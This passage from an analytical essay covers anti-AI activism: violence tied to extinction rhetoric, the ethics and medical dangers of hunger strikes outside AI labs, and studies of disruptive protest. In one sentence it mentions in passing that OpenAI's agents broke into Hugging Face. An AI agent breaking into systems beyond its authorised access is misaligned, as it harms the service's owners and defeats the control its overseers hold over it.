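Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Fortune that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama is some evidence for her view, because it linked the danger of extinction to threats against executives. He had written "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" on PauseAI's server in December 2025.

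Kirchner's statements also support her. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he thought almost anything he did was justifiable, because OpenAI was going to kill "every living thing on earth". This is the consistency argument's first premise with no limit on who may be harmed. The magazine City Journal reports that Kirchner also said OpenAI's executives should be charged with attempting to murder eight billion people. It found Stop AI's protests full of references to death and murder.

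A belief that AI will cause extinction probably influenced both men, but it is harder to show that campaigners' rhetoric did. Mowshowitz points out that PauseAI's messages may have affected Moreno-Gama, or he may have joined the server because he was already afraid. If Moreno-Gama's lawyer is right about the psychosis, illness may explain his actions better than anything he read. Campaigners are also not the only source of alarming claims. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quotes Altman's 2015 statement that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". A belief in extinction can't explain the shooting in Indianapolis.

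Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against blaming violence on the mere existence of groups that want AI regulated or paused. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can itself breed resentment and, in a few cases, violence. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, but says no movement can succeed at this every time, given how common mental illness is. If one disturbed person's reaction were enough to silence a warning, nobody could warn about any serious danger.

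Mowshowitz thinks campaigners should say that AI might kill everyone if they believe it, but should stop calling people who work on AI murderers or evil, and stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves. One of his readers objected that drunk drivers go to jail for deaths they didn't intend, so it is odd to separate causing harm from being to blame for it. The reader has a point about responsibility, but Mowshowitz's rule is still a good one, because campaigners have to mention extinction to explain the whole danger but don't have to call anyone a murderer.

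Critics who taunt believers for being peaceful should exercise the same caution. If the claim that AI might kill everyone can help push a disturbed person towards violence, so can the claim that anyone who really believed it would be violent. According to the criminal complaint, Moreno-Gama wrote that he had to lead by example and "show that I am fully sincere in my message".

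## Whether a hunger strike is a justified form of pressure

A hunger striker outside an AI company mainly endangers themselves, unlike someone who throws a firebomb, so the usual moral objection to violence doesn't apply. People can still object that the striker is pressing someone else to take the blame for suffering that person didn't inflict, or that the protest isn't worth the risk to the striker's life.

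### Persuasion and coercion

A fast can persuade an audience by showing how strongly the striker believes something. It can also coerce a target who does not want the blame for a death. In *Domination and Disobedience* (2018), the political theorist Guy Aitchison defines persuasion as offering reasons that the other person may accept or reject, and coercion as interfering with someone's choices to make them do what they otherwise would not. One way to coerce people is to attach a bad consequence to a choice, but the consequence has to matter to them, so a threat to sing in an irritating voice would not be coercive.

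A hunger strike puts serious pressure on a company only if the company believes that the striker might die and that the public would blame it. Guido Reichstadter came closest in 2025, because he promised to continue indefinitely. Denys Sheremet and Sky Parker set time limits, and Elliot Callender set health thresholds, so Anthropic knows that he means to stop before he dies. Callender did warn of bad press if he had to go 40 days or more, but Anthropic has just raised $81 billion and can withstand some bad publicity.

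Anything that makes a fast safer also makes it less coercive, though it may still persuade. Medical Independent's *dual loyalty conflicts in medicine* (2018) describes two doctors who fasted for 24 hours in London's Parliament Square over the treatment of whistleblowers in the health service. Nobody could have feared for their lives, so the protest could work only by drawing attention to their complaint. But a short fast is weaker evidence of sincerity than a long one, so even a striker who only wants to persuade has some reason to take risks.

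As Delmas points out in *The Right to Hunger Strike* (2023), Gandhi condemned the prison hunger strikes of the English suffragettes and Irish republicans as violent and close to blackmail. He saw his own fasts as pleas to fellow Indians, but they could coerce too. In 1932 he fasted against a plan to give separate electorates to Dalits, then known as untouchables. The Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar had wanted the separate electorates but gave them up while Gandhi's life was in danger.

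The AI strikers have also mixed the two methods. Reichstadter appealed to conscience when he said he hoped to find ten people of integrity at Anthropic, and he tried to force a decision when he promised to fast until Dario Amodei met him.

### When pressure on a company is legitimate

Delmas thinks that pressuring a target by threatening to starve oneself is coercive, but not necessarily wrong. She also calls deliberate starvation violent, though strikers direct the violence at themselves. By her definition, the AI hunger strikes were nonviolent only in the sense that they hurt nobody but the strikers.

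Aitchison defends coercive protest in a democracy, but only against domination that is both intense and entrenched. Domination here means power that the people under it cannot control. It is intense when those who hold the power abuse it in ways that damage the basic interests of others, including future people. It is entrenched when it distorts public life so badly that good arguments no longer bring change. He thinks, for example, that activists may occupy land to stop a pipeline because the American oil industry has so much influence over policy.

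AI companies meet the first condition if they really are risking everyone's lives without permission. The second is harder to establish. The companies can afford far more lobbyists than their critics can, but Connor Leahy's experience in Congress suggests that argument still works on some legislators, so campaigners have less excuse for coercion. They would have a much better excuse if Congress understood the danger and wanted to act, but gave way to the companies. Aitchison thinks this has already happened with climate change, where campaigners won the public debate long ago without getting the policies they needed.

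What the striker demands also matters. Several philosophers whom Aitchison discusses accept a little coercion to make powerful people engage with an issue, but not to dictate what they decide. Reichstadter's request for an explanation would pass this test, but his demand that Anthropic stop developing AI would not. Callender's demand for a product warning falls somewhere between the two, because it would require Anthropic to warn its customers but leave them to decide whether to use the product.

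Aitchison finds the limit too strict because powerful people can agree to talk and then change nothing. The limit also suits governments better than companies, since the philosophers who propose it want to protect decisions that citizens have made together, and nobody voted for Anthropic's research plans. Still, elected legislators have so far left that research legal, so a striker who forces the company to stop is partly overriding them.

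A striker's willingness to suffer doesn't make the demand a good one. Delmas gives the example of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer, who went on hunger strike for a better PlayStation and more adult games. She thinks a prison should protect him from punishment and forced feeding, record his complaint and let him see a doctor, but it does not have to give him the games. Similarly, someone can defend Reichstadter's right to fast and still think Amodei had no duty to do what he asked.

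### Prisoners and free citizens

Most writing on the ethics of hunger strikes is about prisoners. *Hunger strikes, media and politics*, a 2021 book chapter, argues that a hunger strike's meaning depends on its setting, such as whether it takes place in a democracy or under an authoritarian regime, and in a prison or a church. The World Medical Association's guidance for doctors, the *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991), says that hunger strikers are usually people who lack other ways of making their demands known.

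Albert Woodfox spent more than four decades in solitary confinement in Louisiana. Delmas recounts that he and his fellow prisoners always tried the official complaint procedures before going on hunger strike, but the procedures systematically failed. Woodfox came to regard the hunger strike as their most effective protest. Callender, by contrast, can publish his views, lobby legislators and join a rally, so he can't claim that starving himself is his only way to be heard.

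Delmas argues that prisoners need a special right to hunger strike because prisons punish strikers, isolate them and sometimes feed them by force. People outside prison need only the ordinary right to protest. Callender already has that right, but having it doesn't help show that his tactic is good.

The difference also affects who is to blame if a striker dies. A prison controls its prisoners' lives and owes them a duty of care. Anthropic does not hold Callender, who is free to leave and eat. Reichstadter argued that Anthropic was endangering him anyway. He told The San Francisco Standard that the company's chief executive had admitted the technology put Reichstadter's life and his children's lives at risk. His complaint is therefore more personal than that of some free strikers. Parapraxis' *The Embodying Politic* describes strikers in powerful countries who starve in public to represent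 violence that others suffer elsewhere. But even if Anthropic is endangering Reichstadter, it did not make him fast, so it would not be responsible for his death in the way a prison might be.

Aitchison accepts coercive protest as a substitute for political rights when people, such as undocumented migrants, lack an effective say in politics. American citizens protesting in San Francisco do not fit this description well. Sheremet fits it a little better, because he came from Amsterdam to protest against a company in London with an American owner. Most of the people a dangerous AI could kill cannot vote in either Britain or the United States, and children cannot vote anywhere. But nobody chose the strikers to speak for these people. Aitchison wants protesters to be accountable to those most affected by their actions, and a lone striker who decides when to begin and what to demand is accountable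 to very few people.

### What a long fast does to the body

The danger depends on what the striker gives up and for how long. Haselwarter, Kuehlmeyer and Wild (2024) distinguish three kinds of fast in *Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes*.

| Kind of fast | What the striker takes | Survival | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Fluids, sugar and vitamins | Usually longer than in a total fast | 45 migrants in Belgium drank sweetened drinks for 64 days, and all survived |
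| Total | Fluids but no solid food | Two to three months on average | Reichstadter took water, vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days |
| Dry | Nothing | Death within about a week | About 50 asylum seekers in Germany stopped drinking, and many were seriously ill within days |

The average survival time for a total fast applies to a person of normal weight, and thinner people have less stored energy. Fasting until shortly before the average time of death is also unsafe, because permanent damage can come earlier. The ten Irish republican prisoners who died in 1981 had fasted for between 46 and 73 days. A 40-day fast without calories would bring Callender within six days of the shortest of those fasts.

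Health problems can also start early in a fast. Michaël Trazzi told Mikhail Samin that he was watching his health, that medics near King's Cross were willing to help, and that he thought the fast was relatively safe so far. Trazzi fainted about a week in. His precautions arguably worked, since he stopped when two doctors advised him to, but someone who faints on a city pavement can be badly hurt before a doctor arrives.

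Long fasts can also damage the judgement a striker needs to decide when to stop. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, an earlier study of the German strike, explains that they can cause amnesia, delusions and psychotic episodes. This is the main weakness of Callender's thresholds if he is the only person checking them, because he chose them while well fed and may have to apply them while confused. They would protect him much better if he gave them to a doctor in writing, with instructions for what to do if he later disagreed.

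Eating again after a long hunger strike can cause refeeding syndrome, which can be fatal. During a long fast, the body switches from burning glucose to burning fat and protein, and its stores of phosphorus, potassium and magnesium run down. When the striker eats, cells suddenly need these minerals and vitamin B1 to process the food, so they draw them out of the blood. The body also retains salt and water. *Management of Refeeding Syndrome in Medical Inpatients* (Reber, Friedli and colleagues, 2019) lists impaired organs and irregular heartbeat among the results.

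Nobody has a reliable figure for how often hunger strikers develop refeeding syndrome. *Incidence and Impact of Refeeding Syndrome*, a study from an Italian hospital, cites a review of 35 studies that found rates from zero to 62 percent. A striker who plans to stop at a certain weight therefore needs a plan for the first meals too. Delmas cites a French study in which about nine in ten prison hunger strikers got no help with eating again. A striker on a San Francisco pavement has to arrange that help without any institution's support.

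### Consent and the duties of doctors

Under the Declaration of Malta, which the World Medical Association revised in 2017, a doctor should examine hunger strikers at the start, explain the dangers in plain language, and ask them to say what they have understood. The doctor must also check that no mental illness is preventing them from making an informed decision. The doctor should then ask them daily whether they want to continue and what they want done if they can no longer communicate.

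Doctors should speak with each hunger striker in private, because other strikers may be pressing that person to go on. If a competent person still refuses food, doctors must not force-feed them, even to save their life. They also must not make treatment conditional on ending the fast. They can give frank medical advice, as Trazzi's doctors did, as long as the striker makes the decision.

Most of this guidance is for prisons, where the greatest danger is that doctors will serve the authorities instead of the patient. Outside prison, doctors may be too close to the strikers. Haselwarter and colleagues found that volunteer doctors often sympathise with the cause. Strikers may trust them more as a result, but may also ask them for painkillers that make it easier to continue the strike. Strikers who want to stop may secretly ask a doctor for food, and the rest of the group may threaten to exclude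 the doctor for helping.

The AI strikes have been small, and nothing suggests that anyone forced a striker to continue, but strikers may have felt milder pressure. Reichstadter coached Sheremet on vitamins by video call, and Sheremet told him to "keep it up". Reichstadter also kept a count of the days on a sign, and Callender has posted daily updates. A visible count helps reporters, but it also makes stopping feel like a failure. Callender partly guarded against this by saying at the start that he would stop if he found a better use of his time.

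### The argument over the 2025 strikes

Samin wrote that he had great empathy and respect for the 2025 strikers but wished they had not started. He thought a hunger strike could be very powerful if it had a just demand, a sound strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain. He thought these strikes did not meet those conditions because he saw no chance that AI companies would stop for a few outsiders. He had talked to Reichstadter beforehand and thought he was "vibe-protesting", by which he meant doing what felt right in an emergency without a worked-out idea of how it would change anything.

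Trazzi replied that he had thought hard about why his fast would help and did not feel powerless. A supporter said the strikes could work by getting people to discuss extinction from AI seriously, and challenged critics to say what else these particular people should be doing. That challenge is fair, because a critic who thinks the strikers are wasting their talents should be able to name a better use for those talents.

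Someone who had talked to Trazzi before he began argued that DeepMind could ignore him if he was not willing to die. If he did die, they said, the movement would lose a useful person and DeepMind should still ignore him. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who had reported the post about Reichstadter's fast also thought the fast could neither coerce Anthropic nor reach people who did not already sympathise.

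Both critics were probably right about coercion. But the commenter underestimated the press coverage, and the dilemma doesn't apply to a fast meant to persuade. The person who posed the dilemma accepted that Trazzi had got publicity but worried that the strikes would push the movement towards Stop AI's style of protest. One doubter became more favourable after hearing that Trazzi had talked to sympathetic DeepMind staff, and suggested that if one chief executive answered a striker, those who stayed silent would look worse. Samin disagreed and offered to bet against it.

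The deepest disagreement was over risking one's life. Samin wanted a strong norm of assuming that people who decide to sacrifice their lives have reasoned wrongly, especially when others who share their values think the sacrifice will not help. One participant replied that even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth dying for. This person thought the rules against gambling with other people's lives mostly do not apply to one's own, and compared the strikers to researchers who experiment on themselves.

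Another participant replied that people have thrown away their lives for causes often enough to justify a firm rule, and particularly feared that a suicidal person would use extinction risk to justify dying instead of getting help.

An invented example supports Samin's norm. Suppose 100 people each conclude that a life-threatening fast would help, and only 5 are right. The fasts do net harm if the harm from each mistaken one is more than a nineteenth of the good from each helpful one. A death could easily do that much harm if it made the movement look like a cult or led someone else to copy it. Someone deciding whether to fast is also badly placed to know whether they are one of the five.

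The norm does not rule out every hunger strike. A healthy adult who fasts for four days under a doctor's supervision takes a small risk and needs only a modest reason. Samin's opponents did not think the 2025 strikers were risking their lives, but Samin objected that nobody knew what would make them stop. Callender's published conditions partly answer that objection, but they do not show how fasting for 40 days would achieve more than fasting for ten.

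### Imitation and what organisers owe

Trazzi partly hoped that others would join in, and Sheremet did. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter had warned that publicity would encourage this. If a strike works by inspiring imitation, the first striker bears some responsibility for the health of those who follow. One critic thought it would be especially bad to draw in people willing to take more risk than the original striker.

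Some of the people most likely to copy a fast are the least able to do it safely. The AI safety movement attracts many young people, and some are in distress about the future. Laiba Rehman, for example, cries over it several times a week. A public hunger strike could make it seem admirable for someone with an eating disorder not to eat, or for someone who feels hopeless to get hurt.

Studies have found that prominent coverage of suicide can lead to further deaths, so press guidelines advise against glorifying it. A hunger strike with a stopping point differs from suicide, and the World Medical Association says that strikers rarely wish to die. Campaigners could still take the same precaution by reporting a striker's demands without celebrating how many days the striker has lasted.

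The forum commenter proposed keeping posts about the fast out of sight. That might protect a few vulnerable readers, but it would also hide the medical warnings and the arguments against joining, and newspapers would cover the strike anyway. Campaigners can do more good by making it hard to join on impulse. They should turn away anyone under 18 and require everyone else to see a doctor who has no part in the campaign. Each striker should name someone outside the group who can call for help, and should be able to stop without explaining why in public. The group should also care for strikers while they start eating again.

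Most of the AI strikes began with one or two people and no organisation to enforce such rules, so the responsibility falls on the strikers who invite others to follow them and on the groups that publicise their fasts. Stop AI and PauseAI could refuse to promote any strike that lacked these safeguards.

A relay would reduce the danger further. Medical Independent reports that during a hunger strike by Polish doctors, colleagues monitored the participants and healthy volunteers replaced anyone whose condition caused concern. AI campaigners could do the same with fasts of two or three days each. The protest could then last for months without anyone starving for weeks, and a long list of volunteers would show that many people cared. But a relay would give up most of the threat of a single long fast. More people would also feel pressure to sign up, so the doctor's check would matter even for a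 short fast.

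## What the evidence says about disruptive protest

A blockade can make people dislike the protesters without changing what they think about AI. It can also make a lawful group such as PauseAI look more reasonable, or put AI in the news for a day. Researchers have measured these effects separately, mostly in protests about climate change, animal rights and race. Nobody seems to have published an experiment or survey on how the public reacted to the AI blockades and hunger strikes.

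### Whether extreme tactics cost a movement support

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments comparing how people judged movements that used milder or more extreme tactics. It defines a protest as extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so blocking a highway counts as well as vandalism. When the tactics were more extreme, participants supported the movement less in all six experiments and its central cause less in five. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, puts the total sample at 3,399.

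People who already agreed with a movement reacted in much the same way. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the research, conservatives supported the anti-abortion movement less after reading about activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who had stopped his supporters from driving to a campaign event. Participants tended to see extreme tactics as immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the activists and made them identify less with the movement. A blockade might therefore put off even people who already worry about AI.

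Activists may not expect this. In a pilot study of 121 activists by the same researchers, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they thought such tactics would increase public support.

But the experiments don't account for publicity, the main reason for blocking a door. Every participant read about a protest, mild or extreme, while outside the laboratory most people never hear about a peaceful rally. An organiser often has to choose between a blockade that reaches the news and a rally that doesn't, and the experiments don't show which wins more support overall. Public support may not be the aim either. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) quotes the researchers' observation that some activists protest to express themselves, without calculating the long-term effects. Michaël Trazzi did calculate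 the effects of his protest, including those on DeepMind's staff, but these experiments tested only the wider public.

Later studies agree that disruptive protest reduces support for the protesters, but disagree about whether it reduces support for their cause. The largest is *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. They read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, while a control group read about none of these. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The more extreme the action, the bigger the drop. The office occupation closely resembles what students did at OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026.

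Other experiments found no harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 people in the UK. Blockading and spray-painting property turned participants against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) got a similar result for protests that obstruct the public. In *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (2026), blockades and symbolic attacks on art did not change support for the protesters' policies. They did reduce sympathy for the protesters, mainly among left-leaning people, since right-leaning people had little to begin with.

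The size of the studies may explain some of this disagreement. If a blockade lowered support for a policy by a tenth of a standard deviation, an experiment with 511 people in two equal groups would detect the drop only about one time in five. If the French researchers divided their sample equally, their groups of about 1,600 people would have let them detect it about four times in five. Their result is therefore good evidence that a protest can hurt its cause, while the smaller studies suggest any damage is modest.

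### Whether radicals help moderates

The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme members have on support for its moderate members. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in 1984 in research on the American civil rights movement. He found that white donors gave more money to moderate Black organisations, such as the NAACP, as more radical ones became active. He counted Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radical organisations.

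History alone can't show whether radical groups affect support for moderate ones, because radicals may turn to extreme tactics when a moderate group is already winning most of the attention. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg therefore ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants first read about an activist group whose tactics and aims were either moderate or radical. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

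In the first experiment, the radical version of an animal rights group blocked traffic and company offices, threw blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. In the second, climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The moderate group gained support in both experiments. In the climate experiment, its average support was 73.2 points among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among those who had read about moderate ones. Willingness to sign its petition or attend its events was also higher, at 53.1 compared with 48.9. The gain in support was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered the radical group's own support by almost a full point while raising the moderate group's by a quarter of a point. Support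 for the broader cause did not change.

The radical group's tactics produced the effect, and its aims made almost no difference. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban may therefore do little to make PauseAI's pause look moderate, but its blockades might help. The blockades might also be too mild to have this effect, because sitting in a doorway is much less extreme than throwing stones at employees' cars.

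Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to notice. They expect the effect to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates are one group. PauseAI had this problem when Fortune profiled it together with Stop AI. The researchers think a moderate group may gain more if it openly distances itself from the radicals, so Holly Elmore may have helped PauseAI by expelling Stop AI's founders.

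Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a University of Hamburg article on a review of this research, recommends that radical and moderate groups emphasise the grievances they share. PauseAI, for example, can repeat Stop AI's warning about extinction while rejecting its lawbreaking.

The effect isn't reliable, though. The French experiment tested for it directly, with almost three times as many participants, and found no increase in support for a more moderate climate group.

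### Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade

The best test outside the laboratory comes from Britain, where Just Stop Oil, a small climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022 by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it hired the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people just before the blockade. YouGov reached 1,415 of them again in the following two weeks. Ostarek and colleagues published the research in 2024.

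Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group than Just Stop Oil, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, equivalent to about 1.75 million more people across the country. The people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to be those who had become more favourable towards Friends of the Earth by the largest amount.

The UN's COP27 climate summit began the day before the blockade and was in the news throughout. Social Change Lab argues that the summit can't explain everything, because awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. That is reasonable, but someone who became more interested in the environment that fortnight might both notice the blockade and become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. There was also no comparison group, since the whole country could see the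 news.

Even if the link is causal, it explains only part of the rise. Each extra point of awareness was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness grew by 0.21 points. Multiplying these gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. Very roughly, then, awareness of the blockade might account for about one percentage point of the 2.6-point rise.

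Support for climate policies also rose, and the researchers credit this mainly to the summit. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were slightly less likely to support those policies, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. There were weak signs of polarisation, with people who disliked environmental groups becoming less supportive and people who liked them becoming more so.

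Berglund, Davis and Finnerty followed Just Stop Oil for three years for *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (2026). The group was very good at getting attention. In April 2023, newspapers mentioned it more often than Extinction Rebellion, even though Extinction Rebellion held a march that month at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest.

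The attention did little to spread Just Stop Oil's message. In July 2023 the researchers surveyed a non-representative sample of 250 people. Although 83 percent had heard of the group, only 7 percent could say roughly what it wanted, which was an end to new oil and gas licences. Many took the name literally. Reporters explained the demand less often as they got used to the protests. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group stated it clearly, but in June 2023 only 2 of 34 did. The Guardian was one of the friendlier papers, while the Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots" in almost a third of its articles on the group over two years.

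Still, Just Stop Oil may have helped put oil licences on the political agenda. The number of articles mentioning the licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after coverage of the group increased. Both main parties took positions on the issue, and the Conservative government used the group's unpopularity to argue for new licences. Public opinion moved against banning new licences that summer, mainly among Conservative voters, but had moved back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments caused the shift, because so few people knew what Just Stop Oil was asking for.

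Only 16 percent of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, but concern about climate change stayed high. When the group ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, it announced that it had won its demand, because the Labour government had stopped issuing oil and gas licences. Nobody can tell whether Labour would have done so without the protests.

The clearest harm from Just Stop Oil's protests was legal. Ministers cited the group to justify new restrictions on protest, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to four or five years in prison. In 2023 only 29 percent of the public supported prison for peaceful but disruptive acts such as blocking a road. But when asked a year later about Just Stop Oil's members in particular, most people welcomed the harsh sentences. If a movement's radicals become that unpopular, its lawful campaigners may also face stricter rules.

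### Protest and voting in the 1960s

Most of these studies rely on surveys, but Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, looked at how people voted. He studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and argued that disruption let a small and often hated minority get its concerns into the news and onto politicians' agendas.

According to PoliSciData, a political science site, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. These protests drew attention to civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked about social control instead. Violent protests probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 election, which may have been enough to decide the result.

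Wasow used rainfall to try to separate the effect of violence from other differences between places. Rain tends to keep people indoors, so he compared rainy and dry areas in the weeks after King's assassination in April 1968. Rain that spring should have had little effect on the November election except by preventing riots.

Ryan Enos, a political scientist who studies race and voting, advises caution. He points out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots came near the peak of racial tension in the twentieth century and did far more damage than more recent unrest.

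Wasow gives AI campaigners a stronger reason to avoid violence than the survey experiments do, because he measured a backlash in actual votes. His encouraging finding about nonviolent protest is harder to apply to them. Television viewers in the 1960s saw police beating peaceful marchers, while officers in San Francisco offered Wynd Kaufmyn a spot on the pavement and gave the Anthropic protesters tickets. Joly and colleagues also found that attacks by bystanders made no difference to people's sympathy for climate blockaders.

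### How the results fit together

The results look less contradictory once they are sorted by whose support the researchers measured.

| Study | The disruptive group | A more moderate group | The cause or its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | Lost support | – | Lost support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Lost support | Gained a little | No change |
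| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Lost support | No change | Lost support |
| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene Magazine | Lost support | – | No clear change |
| Joly and colleagues | Judged negatively | – | No clear change |
| *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* | Lost support | – | No change |
| Social Change Lab | – | Gained a little | No clear change linked to the protest |

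Nearly all the entries in the first column agree, so Stop AI's blockades will probably make it unpopular. They can still be worthwhile if the attention is valuable enough. Suppose a rally reaches a million voters and wins over 5 percent of them, a gain of 50,000. A blockade that reaches 30 million, wins over 2 percent and puts off 1 percent gains 300,000. If it instead wins over 1 percent and puts off 2 percent, it loses 300,000. Experiments can estimate the percentages and newspaper studies can estimate the audience, but hardly anyone has measured both for the same protest.

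Reviewers disagree about what the evidence shows overall. Grist reports that a Yale Program on Climate Change Communication review of 50 recent studies found that protests tend to move news coverage and public opinion towards the climate cause, without an apparent backlash even when the tactics are disruptive. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and notes that conflicting results often come from different research methods. *Do protests work*, a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that opinions expressed in a laboratory carry over to real life. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, gets a little closer to behaviour by examining people's willingness to support climate action at a cost to themselves. That willingness was associated with how people judged climate activists, and those judgements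 were associated with the activists' tactics and with media framing.

### Hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004

Hunger strikes have a better reputation for success than blockades, largely because of one historical study. *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) used news reports to examine hunger strikes around the world over almost a century. It describes the typical strike as small, brief and "relatively successful" against the state.

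Relying on news reports probably makes hunger strikes look more successful than they are. Newspapers may never mention a prisoner who gives up after three days, but they will almost certainly report one who forces a minister to back down. If 200 of 1,000 strikes succeed, and newspapers report half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, a researcher will find 100 successes and 80 failures. The success rate will appear to be 56 percent when it is actually 20 percent. Deaths also make news, so news reports could sometimes make strikes look less successful than they are.

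The success rate of hunger strikes also depends on what the strikers demand. A prisoner who wants a blanket is asking for much less than Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI, but each counts as one strike. It is also unclear how to score a strike when the authorities grant only part of the demand, or grant it years later.

Even a perfect record of these strikes would be a poor guide to hunger strikes over AI. Scanlan and colleagues found that hunger strikes appeal to powerless people and tend to occur when political opportunities are few. They also studied pressure on governments, which often hold the striker in custody and can grant the demand. None of the hunger strikers who protested outside Anthropic or Google DeepMind had won their demands by 2 December 2026, though there have been too few strikes to calculate a useful success rate.

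One finding that does fit the AI strikes, emphasised by Scanlan and colleagues, is that hunger strikes can mobilise people who are neither the striker nor the target. This is the strikers' most plausible route to influence, since a company that won't listen to a protester outside may still listen to its own researchers or to a legislator.

### The 3.5 percent figure

Activists often say that a nonviolent movement will win if 3.5 percent of the population joins it. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which Chenoweth wrote with Maria Stephan, covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak.

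Chenoweth has since described the figure as a rule of thumb and warned against treating it as a law. A 2020 update identified two exceptions, an uprising in Brunei in 1962 and the protests in Bahrain that began in 2011. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Movements that did reach it were usually already very popular, so the high turnout may have been a sign that they were winning as well as a reason they won.

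In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people, roughly twelve times the crowd at the 1982 nuclear freeze march.

The bigger problem is that the 3.5 percent figure is based on movements against dictators. A dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to come to work and people to pay taxes, and a huge movement can persuade enough of them to stop. Anthropic depends on researchers, investors, customers and chip suppliers. It could keep training models while 12 million people marched, unless the march changed the law or the marchers withdrew something the company needed. It could replace 3.5 percent of its engineers if they resigned, but a few dozen of its most important researchers might have more power over it than a crowd of millions.

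Nor does the figure say anything about a campaign that has to win in several countries at once.

### What the public already thinks about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64 percent held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press, conducted the poll from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

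Other pollsters get similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 percent in February. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May, and a few weeks later it found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents held this view. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development over moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China.

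Opinion may have changed very little between February and September, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned. The Pew and AP-NORC polls are only roughly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer. But if events that dominated the news hardly changed opinion, a hunger strike is unlikely to change it much.

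Most people already think AI is moving too fast, so a protest that says only that tells them nothing new. Just Stop Oil was in a similar position, since 82 percent of people in one survey already agreed that climate change was an important issue. Far fewer people are likely to know what recursive self-improvement (RSI) is, why it might be dangerous, or what a treaty would require. A protest would have to teach them this, and although Just Stop Oil became famous, not many people learned even its simple demand about oil licences.

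Elliot Callender's product warning avoids some of this difficulty, because reporters who describe his demand have to repeat his message. "Stop doing RSI" is shorter but means nothing to people who don't know the abbreviation.

Disruption could still be useful if it made people care more about an opinion they already held, as Just Stop Oil may have done with oil licences. To find out, pollsters would need to ask people before and after a protest how much AI matters to their vote, as well as whether they think AI is moving too fast.

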